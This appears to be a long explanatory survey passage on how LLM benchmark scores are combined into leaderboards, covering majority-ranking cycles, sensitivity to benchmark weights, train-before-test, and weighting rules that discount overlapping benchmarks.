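| Metric | Order on Human Aging | Order on Formal Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 |
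| Speed | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 |

With three models and no ties, rankings are single-peaked if at least one model is never last. That model goes in the middle of the line. On Human Aging, GPT-4 is never last, so the line runs from GPT-4 Turbo through GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Pairwise majority ranks GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4 Turbo third. On Formal Logic, each model is last once, and the majorities form a cycle: GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

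The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why single-peaked rankings can't produce a cycle when the number of voters, here metrics, is odd. If we mark each metric's top model on the line, the model at the middle mark beats every other model by majority. It ranks above any model to its right on every metric whose mark is at the middle or to the left, and those metrics are a majority. The same reasoning applies to models on its left. Once the middle model is removed, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so the same steps find second place, then third.

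Single-peakedness guarantees a consistent majority ranking but isn't necessary for one. In the invented table, B is last on X, C on Y and A on Z, so the rankings aren't single-peaked, but pairwise majority still gave a clear order.

### How orderly real rankings are

The HELM MMLU results support both sides of the argument. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also found 44 subjects in which adding one model to a group of 15 reversed the average-rank order of two existing models. In High School World History, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was the least accurate of the 16 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5.

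The researchers found cycles in 51 subjects, which is almost all of them, but cycles may still be rare within each subject. The researchers checked every combination of three of the six metrics and three models, and counted a subject if they found at least one cycle. With about 22 models, that is around 30,000 combinations per subject.

They tested 83 groups of three to nine models with 42 sets of metrics, for a total of 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of these settings (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. That share depends on how the researchers broke ties between equal scores, and it averaged 30% when they broke ties randomly.

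Much of the order comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. Four of the six metrics in this test were versions of accuracy that differ in how much extra text or formatting they allow. With only these metrics, 411 of 415 settings were fully single-peaked, compared with 1,015 of 3,071, about a third, when speed or output length was included.

Single-peakedness also becomes rarer as the number of models grows. With three metrics, the shares of individual subjects with single-peaked rankings were:

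| Number of models | HELM MMLU | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% |

The real rankings are far more orderly than chance, but a leaderboard with dozens of models would rarely meet the condition in full.

Pairwise majority did better than might be expected from these figures, giving a consistent ranking in 94% of all cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, the share was 99.9%, probably because two nearly identical accuracy rankings outvote the third. With one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, where the trade-offs are real, it was 81%.

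A consistent majority ranking can still be uncertain. Gordienko and colleagues took the cases with a consistent majority ranking for accuracy, speed and output length, and redrew the questions 10,000 times per subject. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples on average, but the full order stayed the same in only 76%.

It is unclear how far these results apply when the voters are benchmarks. Benchmarks of general ability may agree more than accuracy and speed do, which would make cycles rarer. But a large suite has many more voters, and in the HELM data the share of single-peaked subjects fell from 77% with three metrics to 39% with six.

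Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority results directly when the rankings lack a suitable structure. If the results contain a cycle, a publisher can still name a winner when one model beats all the others. Otherwise, the publisher can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, comparing seven older types of model on accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the datasets had single-peaked rankings, but 40 gave a complete order and another 21 had a clear winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded at least one model.

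## Why more varied suites can be easier to upset

Zhang and Hardt found that, across 18 suites, the more the model rankings differed from task to task, the more the combined ranking moved under changes that, in their view, should not affect it. This is evidence against the expectation that varied benchmarks steady a combined ranking better than similar ones do.

### Measuring diversity and sensitivity

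Zhang and Hardt measure a suite's diversity as one minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a statistic for the agreement among several rankings at once. For n tasks and m models:

diversity = 1 − 12S/(n²(m³ − m))

A model's rank sum is the total of its ranks over all the tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. If every task ranks the models identically, the diversity is 0. In the earlier invented table of models A, B and C on benchmarks X, Y and Z, the rank sums are 5, 6 and 7, so S = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the diversity is 1 − 24/216 = 0.89.

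Sensitivity is the largest change in the combined ranking that a certain kind of interference can cause. The interference depends on the aggregation rule:

- If a suite uses mean scores, Zhang and Hardt add label noise, which means replacing the correct answers to some of a task's questions with random ones. All models then score at chance level on those questions, so the task should still rank them in the same order. A program searches for the amount of noise in each task that most upsets the combined ranking.
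- If a suite uses win rates, they add models. They start with the top fifth of the leaderboard and search for the group of lower-ranked models whose inclusion most upsets the order at the top.

They report the change in ranking as the share of model pairs whose order reverses and as the largest move by any one model, expressed as a fraction of the longest possible move. The search is approximate, so the worst case may be worse than reported.

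### Results for 18 suites

For the seven suites that use mean scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by the share of pairs reversed, and 0.77 when they used the largest move. For the eleven that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt estimated missing scores in some of those eleven suites, which may have weakened the relationship. The trend lines also include two artificial suites, one made of copies of a single task and one of random scores. If the correlations include these two suites as well, they probably overstate the relationship among real suites.

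Three of the suites with mean scores show the contrast. The average correlation between tasks follows from the diversity.

| Suite | Diversity | Average Spearman correlation between tasks | Pairs reversed | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (top 100 models) | 0.82 | 0.02 | 54% | 85 of 99 places |
| GLUE (87 models) | 0.16 | 0.82 | 11% | 62 of 86 places |
| SuperGLUE (28 models) | 0.13 | 0.85 | 12% | 9 of 27 places |

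An unrelated ranking would reverse about half of all pairs, so in the worst case the Open LLM Leaderboard keeps almost none of its order. But the leaderboard's diversity is also close to 0.83, the average for six random rankings. The diversity measure can't distinguish benchmarks that test different abilities from benchmarks that are just noisy.

Zhang and Hardt suggest that the contrast arises because GLUE's tasks are more alike and because the Open LLM Leaderboard accepted almost any model, including unreliable ones. A third reason is that they used only the leaderboard's top 100 models. Among models with similar totals, one that does better on some tasks must do worse on others, which lowers the correlations between tasks.

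As a check, the researchers randomly split ImageNet, an image recognition test, into 20 tasks. The ranking of models barely changed, so having many tasks doesn't by itself make a suite sensitive.

More than half of the suites with win rates had a model that could move at least half the possible distance in the ranking. These figures cover few models. One suite of image-generation tests had 40% of its pairs reversed, but the top fifth of its 26 models is only five models, so four of ten pairs were reversed. In most of the MMLU subjects that Gordienko and colleagues studied, one new model was enough to cause an upset.

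### Label noise as a change of weights

Suppose that a share α of a task's labels stays correct and the rest become random. A model with an original score of s now scores

αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score from random labels, such as 25% on a four-option test. The second term is the same for every model, so it can't affect the order. What remains is the original score multiplied by α. If two models score 70% and 60% and half the labels become random, their scores fall to 47.5% and 42.5%, and the lead shrinks from 10 points to 5. The task now has half its former influence on the mean.

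Adding label noise to a task therefore has the same effect as lowering its weight, apart from some chance error. The search could keep as few as 1% of a task's labels, or fewer when the tasks' scores differed greatly in spread, so one task could count at least 100 times as much as another. In effect, a mean-score suite's sensitivity is the worst case over almost all possible weightings.

In the example with A, B and C, equal weights give the order B, C, A. If X and Y keep a weight of 1 and Z has a weight of w, the totals are:

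- A: 163 + 30w
- B: 160 + 45w
- C: 156 + 40w

Model A passes C once w falls below 0.7 and passes B once w falls below 0.2, moving from last place to first. More extreme weights can reverse the whole order. With weights of 1 for X, 0.1 for Y and 0.05 for Z, the ranking is A, C, B.

Adding models to a win-rate leaderboard has a similar effect. If A ranks above B on a task with three models between them, A gets four more wins than B from that task. Adding two models that fall between them raises the difference to six, so the task counts for more in the comparison of A with B.

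Zhang and Hardt call label noise an irrelevant change because it doesn't alter the ranking on any individual task. But the relative weight of the tasks is relevant to a combined ranking, since a user who cares mostly about Z has good reason to rank B above A.

### Luck of the draw and choice of weights

This trade-off is consistent with the evidence that averaging reduces error, because the two results concern different changes. Averaging makes a ranking depend less on which benchmarks the suite happens to contain, while the sensitivity Zhang and Hardt describe comes from changing the weights after the scores are known.

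Suppose A leads B by an average of 4 points over a large pool of benchmarks, and its lead varies from one benchmark to another with a standard deviation of 5 points. A suite takes some of these benchmarks at random. If the leads are independent and normally distributed, the chances are:

| Number of benchmarks | Plain mean wrongly puts B ahead | Some weighting reverses the plain mean's order |
|---|---|---|
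| 1 | 21% | 0% |
| 4 | 5% | 61% |
| 9 | 0.8% | 88% |
| 16 | 0.07% | 98% |

With 16 benchmarks, the plain mean almost always ranks the two models correctly. But B will nearly always do better on at least one of the 16, and someone who puts enough weight on that benchmark can rank B first. The order of two models stays the same under every weighting only if the same model does better on all the benchmarks, and such pairs become rarer as a varied suite grows.

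A suite made of 16 copies of one benchmark would have a sensitivity of zero, because no choice of weights could change its ranking. It would still put B ahead 21% of the time, so low sensitivity is not evidence that a ranking is accurate.

Both effects arise because models have strengths specific to particular benchmarks. This is why spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks raised the projected reliability in Hardy and colleagues' study of agents. These strengths also lead benchmarks to rank models differently, which makes a broad suite worth having but means that changing the benchmarks' weights can change the overall ranking.

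There is a similar confusion in *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence needed to claim record results. It argues that adding tasks often fails to stabilise a ranking because tasks aren't independent, and it points out that different subsets of tasks produce different winners. Shared flaws do limit how much averaging can help, but different winners are poor evidence of shared flaws. Highly correlated tasks would tend to produce the same winner whatever the subset, while small subsets of independent tasks can easily disagree.

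### Milder changes of weights

Few publishers would give one benchmark 100 times the weight of another. But when Zhang and Hardt required at least 10% of each task's labels to stay correct, the largest change in a model's rank still ranged from 18% to 71% of the maximum possible across the real suites. When they required at least half the labels to stay correct, so that no task counted more than twice as much as another, the share of pairs of models that switched order on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%, though one model could still move about 45 places.

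Those figures apply when someone searches for the most damaging weights. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, instead drew weights at random 10,000 times, using the leaderboard's second version, with six new benchmarks and 4,576 models. The table shows how often the winner differed from the winner under equal weights (16.7% for each benchmark).

| Standard deviation of each weight | Draws with a different winner |
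|---|---|
| 4.8 points | 12% |
| 6.7 points | 19% |
| 14.1 points | 38% |
| 29.5 points | 63% |

In the first row, most weights lie between about 12% and 21%, a range that reasonable designers might well choose from. Even so, about one draw in eight produced a new winner. In the third row, where every combination of weights was equally likely, 23 models came first at least once.

First place is the most fragile part of the ranking. Sha and Zhao also removed one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which is the same as setting its weight to zero. The leader fell to fourth place, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, and only about 2.7% of all pairs changed order. Removing the two most influential benchmarks reversed about 12% of pairs. This is far below Zhang and Hardt's 54%, partly because the full leaderboard contains many weak models that no sensible weighting would put near the top. Dehghani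 and colleagues saw the same pattern when comparing model designs. Several designs ranked first as the tasks changed, but three weak ones never reached the top five.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked 304 models on *ReLE*, a Chinese-language suite of about 208,000 questions, under three weightings that a user might want. The first favoured language and general reasoning, the second gave 60% of the weight to education, medicine, finance and law, and the third gave 50% to reasoning and maths and 20% to agent tasks. The largest change in a model's rank between weightings averaged 11.4 places, and 23% of the models moved by at least 20. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first under the first weighting and twelfth under the third.

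On two older Chinese suites, C-Eval and CLUE, the average changes were only about 4 to 6 places. This fits the trade-off, since scores in ReLE's 22 areas of ability had an average correlation of only 0.26. But C-Eval consists of exam questions and CLUE of language-understanding tasks, so the same weights aren't fully comparable across the three suites. ReLE's average change of 11.4 places is also less than 4% of its list of 304 models, which matters little to someone looking for a good model, though it matters a good deal to a developer who wants to advertise first place.

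### Hidden tests and many notions of best

Allowing many weightings can also make a secret test easier to exploit. Each published score reveals a little about the hidden questions, and developers can use that feedback to fit their next submission to those questions. A leaderboard reveals little if it publishes only clear new records on a single score. With many weightings, far more submissions can set a record under at least one of them, so the leaderboard publishes more scores and reveals more about the questions.

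*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) works out how large a test must be to track the best score reliably in the worst case. With a fixed number of criteria, such as tasks, the necessary size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the necessary size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, although the test sizes also depend on unknown constants.

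They then attacked saved results from four suites. Each submission was a program that sent every question to one of two language models, chosen at random. A final program combined these choices by majority vote, using the leaderboard's feedback to favour the successful ones. When the leaderboard showed only new record average scores, the final program was a false winner in 49% of trials, coming first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When the leaderboard also showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the rate was 95%.

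The attack took 2,048 submissions on one suite and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an ordinary developer would make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal model development causes the same problem.

### Whether disagreement is information

Fang and colleagues regard the movement in ReLE's ranking as useful information, because it shows that models are specialised. To check whether noise could explain the movement, they ran 50 models on the full set of questions instead of their usual sample. The average change in rank fell only from 11.4 to 10.8 places, so most of the movement didn't come from sampling the questions.

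If the disagreement is real, a single ranking has a limit that better weights can't remove. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, no positive weighting can give a combined score whose correlation with both exceeds

√((1 + ρ)/2)

Equal weights reach this limit, which depends on the models being ranked as well as the benchmarks. Among 188 well-known models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on MATH (competition maths) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) had a correlation of −0.64, so the best combined score would have a correlation of only 0.42 with each. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation between the two was about +0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87. Sha and Zhao attribute the difference largely to model size, because large models tend to do better than small ones on both tests, and so the two agree when the list includes models of very different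 sizes.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, doubt that most disagreement between benchmarks reflects lasting differences in ability. Even benchmarks that supposedly test the same skill often contradict one another, probably because developers train their models on different mixtures of data, which prepare some models better for a particular kind of test. If so, part of a suite's diversity is bias from unequal preparation.

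They also reject the advice that users should just pick the benchmark closest to their own needs. No benchmark matches an application exactly, so users always have to generalise to some extent. Many users also train a model further before they deploy it, so its potential matters more to them than its initial score.

### Training every model before the test

Zhang and colleagues prepared all the models in the same way. They took 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it for five passes on that benchmark's training set, tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 trained models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

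| Measure | Ordinary testing | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall correlation between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average share of pairs reversed | 24% | 12% |
| Correlation between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average correlation of NQ-Open (factual questions) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation in the score table explained by one factor | 70% | 86% |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. With half as many reversals between benchmarks, a change of weights should also be less likely to alter the combined ranking.

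The extra training could have created this agreement, for example by favoring models that are easy to train. To check, the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted new text from Wikipedia, technical forums and scientific papers before the extra training. For models not yet trained to follow instructions, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after the extra training, so the agreement seems to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-trained models the correlation was only 0.51, which the researchers expected because instruction training tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

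The result may not extend to the strongest current models, since the models in the study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. After equal training, the main factor in the scores rose with the amount of computing power used in the original training, so much of the agreement between benchmarks may reflect the order from small models to large ones. Benchmarks could still rank models of similar size quite differently. The choice of benchmarks may also have increased the agreement. Most were multiple-choice tests, and the researchers excluded six because of problems during training, such as a lack of improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

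Equal training is also expensive, although fewer benchmarks might be enough if their rankings agree. Many newer benchmarks have no training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the training set with reinforcement learning at test time. The variant brought the rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together and preserved the agreement between two benchmarks that already ranked models similarly.

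Equal training could also change what developers gain from preparing for tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats developers as players in a game and proves that under current benchmarks the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer could always do better by changing strategy alone. If every model receives the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank in order of their underlying quality.

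This method requires training the models, which some companies don't easily allow outsiders to do with their commercial models, so an independent leaderboard could not apply it to all the systems it ranks. The method also measures something different from ordinary testing. Someone who plans to use a model as released needs to know how well it performs now, including any advantage from better preparation.

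## Choosing weights, and what happens when benchmarks overlap

A leaderboard that can't train every model before the test has to combine the scores as they are, so its designers must decide how much each benchmark counts. Equal weights aren't neutral, because each benchmark's influence then depends on what is on the list. In a suite of five benchmarks, each makes up 20% of the mean. If one of them is listed five times, the list has nine entries and that benchmark's share rises to 5/9, or 56%, even though nothing new has been measured.

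Including several related benchmarks has a similar effect to listing one benchmark several times. In the score table that Lin and Lin compiled from developers' own reports, 79 of the 148 benchmarks belong to families with several members. RULER, a test of long texts, appears six times, once for each length of text, so equal weights give it six times the influence of a benchmark that appears once. Benchmarks with different names can also overlap, which is harder to see. The OpenVLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that handle images, averages eight benchmarks by default. One of them, MMStar, took 345 of its 1,500 questions from MathVista, another of the eight, and Lin and Lin found the same question about a timetable in both.

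Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores have the most effect on a plain mean. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores on 158 benchmarks. The middle 80% of scores spanned 64 points on Tau2-bench-Telecom, a set of customer-service tasks, but only 14 points on MMLU-Pro. The scores for each benchmark come from a different set of models, so these spreads aren't strictly comparable.

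A designer can instead set the weights by judgement, fit them to a target ranking, or use a rule that discounts near-duplicates.

### Weights set by judgement

Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its Intelligence Index by judgement. In version 5.0.1, its four equally weighted categories are made up as follows:

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
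| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (10%) and avoiding made-up answers (5%) | 15% |
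| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult questions on reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

Choosing weights by judgement works best when the publisher knows what readers will use the models for. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, which use most of the same evaluations with different weights. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the company bases these weights on how often each capability appears in a field's real tasks. The legal index gives AA-Omniscience 45%, three times its share of the main index, and leaves out the coding tests. The index for strategy and operations gives AutomationBench-AA 35%, compared with 5% in the main index. Since the company publishes all the weights, a reader who disagrees with them can choose others and recalculate.

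When weights are chosen by judgement, there is no test of whether they are right. Artificial Analysis changed the weights in its main index four times in 2026. In January, each of the four categories had a weight of 25%. In June, the company raised the agents category to 34% and cut the general category to 18%, and in October it returned all four to 25%. In October it also halved the weight of GDP.pdf and moved it from the general category to knowledge work.

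Changing the weights alters a model's total even if its answers stay the same. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, with a total of 26.0. The June weights would raise that total to 27.2 if knowledge work replaces the old agents category. A difference of one point can matter, since Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 56 to 55 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the June weights.

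Some choices affect the index without appearing in the official weights. AA-Briefcase rates models through head-to-head comparisons, and the company converts each rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double this to 1.5 points, although the official weight would still be 15%. Benchmarks in different categories can also overlap. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts towards coding and Terminal-Bench-Science towards science, but both require command-line work, so a model that is unusually good at it has an advantage on 25% of the index.

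### Weights fitted to a target

A designer who already has a trusted ranking can look for the weights that best reproduce it. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, call their version of this BenchAlign. It gives every question its own weight, and a model's total is the weighted sum of its scores on the questions. For each pair in which the target ranking puts model A above model B, a program calculates a penalty from their totals, a and b:

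penalty = log(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The penalty is 0.13 if A leads by 2 and 2.13 if A trails by 2. The program adjusts the weights to make the total penalty as small as possible, and the designer can then use those weights to rank new models.

Gutierrez and colleagues used the answers of 4,364 models to 21,065 questions from five benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They had no human ranking of so many models, so they simulated one with reward models, programs trained to imitate the preferences of people or of GPT-4. The reward models rated each model's replies to the prompts of a sixth benchmark, IFEval. The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 30 billion parameters. The table shows how many pairs of these larger models each method put in the same order as the simulated ranking.

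| Method | Helpfulness, ArmoRM | Honesty, ArmoRM | Helpfulness, GPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 60.5% | 61.8% | 47.7% |
| Best single task out of 52 | 67.8% | 69.2% | 60.6% |
| BenchAlign | 76.5% | 77.3% | 63.7% |

ArmoRM and GPT2 are reward models. BenchAlign did best in all three columns, but picking one relevant task gave much of the improvement. With GPT2 as the target, the unweighted benchmarks did slightly worse than chance, and BenchAlign's lead over the best single task was small. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method needs benchmarks that already agree somewhat with the target.

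It also needs a lot of data. Performance levelled off only at around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers identified those 20 with hindsight and found no way to pick them in advance.

Fitting is most useful when the target is reliable but too expensive to extend to every new model, as with the human votes that MixEval was designed to reproduce. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that if a reliable ranking already exists, it is unclear why anyone needs another benchmark. Fitting also carries the target's faults into the weights. If the reward model prefers long replies, questions that long-winded models tend to answer correctly will get more weight. The formula allows negative weights, so a correct answer could lower a model's total.

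### Discounting near-duplicates

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, set the weights without looking at any model's scores. They point out that equal weights already imply a view of the benchmarks, for example that they are all equally different from one another. In their approach, the designer chooses a way to measure the distance between benchmarks, and the weights must then meet five conditions:

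1. Every benchmark has some weight.
2. Benchmarks in symmetrical positions have equal weights. If all the benchmarks are equally far apart, all the weights are equal.
3. Near-identical benchmarks have nearly equal weights.
4. Small changes to the benchmarks, such as a few extra questions, change the weights only slightly.
5. Adding a near-copy of a benchmark has almost no effect on the weights of distant benchmarks.

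Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that the other conditions conflict with a stronger requirement, that a cluster of near-copies always has the same total weight as a single benchmark would. Suppose a suite has one distant benchmark and a cluster of three, so the cluster should have half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each has 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should count as one benchmark within the cluster, which gives them 1/8 each and the third 1/4. This holds however tight the cluster is, so three almost identical benchmarks could have very different weights, which breaks condition 3.

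This method represents each benchmark as a point in space and weights it in proportion to the size of the region within a distance r of it. Where regions overlap, the benchmarks split the overlap equally. For example, if three benchmarks lie on a line at 0, 0.5 and 10, and r = 1, the regions around the first two overlap from −0.5 to 1. Each of these two also has a stretch of length 0.5 to itself. They therefore get 0.5 + 1.5/2 = 1.25 each and the third gets 2, which makes the weights 28%, 28% and 44%. If the first two were identical, the weights would be 25%, 25% and 50%.

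Exact calculation becomes slow in large suites, and the proofs cover only ordinary Euclidean space. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, therefore developed a faster method that works with any measure of distance. It links every pair of benchmarks closer together than a chosen threshold and groups linked benchmarks that have exactly the same neighbours. It splits the weight equally between groups, then equally within each group. It repeats this for many thresholds and averages the resulting weights. Their main example is social media, where thousands of near-identical posts can make an opinion look popular. They prove that the influence gained from near-copies has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of copies.

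These rules best suit a pool that keeps growing, because designers can add benchmarks without renegotiating the weights each time. But the result depends on the measure of distance, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the designer. For example, they describe two of GLUE's tasks, CoLA and SST-2, as similar. In CoLA a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive, so another designer could reasonably consider them quite different.

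Lin and Lin measure distance by comparing written descriptions of the benchmarks. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the distance d between two benchmarks is the angle between their lists. Each benchmark's weight is the inverse of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

crowding of i = Σⱼ exp(−d(i, j)²/(2h²))

weight of i = 1/(crowding of i)

Here h sets the size of a neighbourhood, and Lin and Lin make it a quarter of the median distance between benchmarks. The sum includes the benchmark itself, which contributes 1, so a benchmark with no neighbours has a weight of 1. Two benchmarks a distance h apart each have a crowding of 1.61, and their combined weight is 1.24. Five identical entries each have a crowding of 5 and a weight of 1/5. In the suite of five benchmarks, this brings the repeated benchmark's share back down from 56% to 20%, if the others are far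 away. In the real table, the rule makes the six RULER entries together count as much as about 2.6 average benchmarks instead of six.

### The copying experiment

To test the rule, Lin and Lin took eight benchmarks from their table and added four copies of each in turn, with the same scores and the same gaps, then reranked all 354 model configurations. The copies moved a model by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the crowding rule. Individual models moved by up to 73 places with equal weights and 44 with the rule. When the copies had reworded descriptions, the average movement under the rule rose to 0.96 places.

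In practice, some models would have scores on the copies and others wouldn't, so Lin and Lin repeated the experiment with copies for only some of the models that had the original score. The table shows how many places models moved on average. The last two columns are for a version of the rule with separate weights for each model, and for the faster method of Berriaud and colleagues.

| Models with the copies | Equal weights | Crowding rule | Crowding rule, per model | Berriaud and colleagues |
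|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

When only 25% of the models had the copies, the original crowding rule did worse than equal weights. The rule gives the original and its four copies a fifth of a benchmark's weight each, on the assumption that a model has all five scores. A model with only the original score gets just that one fifth. Suppose two models also have scores on nine unrelated benchmarks. The copied benchmark's share of each model's total weight is then:

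| Weights | Model with only the original | Model with all four copies |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 10% | 10% |
| Equal weights | 10% | 36% |
| Crowding rule | 2% | 10% |
| Crowding rule, per model | 10% | 10% |

Equal weights distort the share for models that have scores on the copies, while the crowding rule distorts it for models that don't. At 25%, most models with a score on the original benchmark have none on the copies, so the crowding rule does more harm than equal weights.

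Calculating crowding separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has results on, solves the problem. If a model has only the original score, that score then gets full weight, and if it has all five scores, each gets a fifth. In all 88 versions of the experiment, this moved the ranking less than equal weights did. Lin and Lin developed this fix after seeing the original rule fail.

Low overlap is common in real data. For a typical benchmark in the table, only 36% of the models that reported it also reported the benchmark with the most similar description. For 66 of the 148 benchmarks, the figure was 25% or less.

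The crowding rule did not measurably improve prediction. Equal weights, the crowding rule and its per-model version differed by less than 0.003 in average correlation with hidden benchmarks, a difference much smaller than the gain from a larger pool. The rule makes a ranking harder to distort by repeating a benchmark, but there is no evidence that it makes an undistorted ranking more accurate.

### Copies and fresh measurements

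In Lin and Lin's simulation, fresh tests of an ability reduced the error, but copies didn't. Copies can even increase the error when every entry has equal weight. Suppose each of the suite's five benchmarks tests a different ability, and their errors are independent with the same variance. The mean's error variance is then the sum of the squared weights times that variance. The table gives it as a multiple of a single benchmark's error variance.

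| Suite | Weight of the repeated ability | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks | 20% | 0.20 |
| One benchmark listed five times | 56% | 0.36 |
| Four fresh tests of that ability, all nine tests weighted equally | 56% | 0.11 |
| Four fresh tests, the ability's weight held at 20% | 20% | 0.17 |

Copying a benchmark raises the error by 79%, because that one benchmark's mistakes count for more than half of the total. Adding new tests with equal weights reduces the error the most, but the mean then mainly measures one ability. Keeping that ability's total weight at 20% reduces the error less, but doesn't change what the suite measures.

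Many real cases fall between these two. For example, Artificial Analysis separately tests models on 13 of the benchmarks in Lin and Lin's table. A second run of the same questions can reduce noise and the effect of one team's software mistakes, but not the biases in the questions. When Lin and Lin added the company's scores as separate entries, the 13 benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weighting. Under the per-model rule, it rose from 33.7% to 35.9% if both entries had the same description, and to 39.4% if their descriptions were written separately. If a designer knows that two entries are the same benchmark, splitting one weight between them is simpler.

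Similar descriptions are a poor guide to whether two benchmarks share errors. Lin and Lin compared about 8,100 pairs of BIG-bench tasks after removing the effect of the models' general ability. Scores were barely more similar between tasks with similar descriptions than between other tasks, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A rule that gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions may therefore discount ones that provide different information. For example, the RULER entries have very similar descriptions, but the model Apertus-8B-Instruct scored 91.2% on the shortest texts and 61.4% on texts 16 times as long.

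### How much the weights matter

Extreme weights can overturn a ranking, as Zhang and Hardt found, but ordinary ones usually change it much less. If all benchmarks have the same spread of scores and every pair has a correlation of r, the correlation between an equally weighted mean of k benchmarks and a mean with weights w is

√((r + (1 − r)/k)/(r + (1 − r)Σw²))

The table applies this formula to the nine evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index and to the suite with one benchmark listed five times.

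| Correlation between benchmarks | Artificial Analysis weights | One of five benchmarks listed five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Even if the nine evaluations were unrelated, the company's weights would give nearly the same totals as equal weights. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the difference almost disappears. This probably helps explain why Lin and Lin's rule had so little effect on prediction, since most benchmarks in their table rank the same strong models highly.

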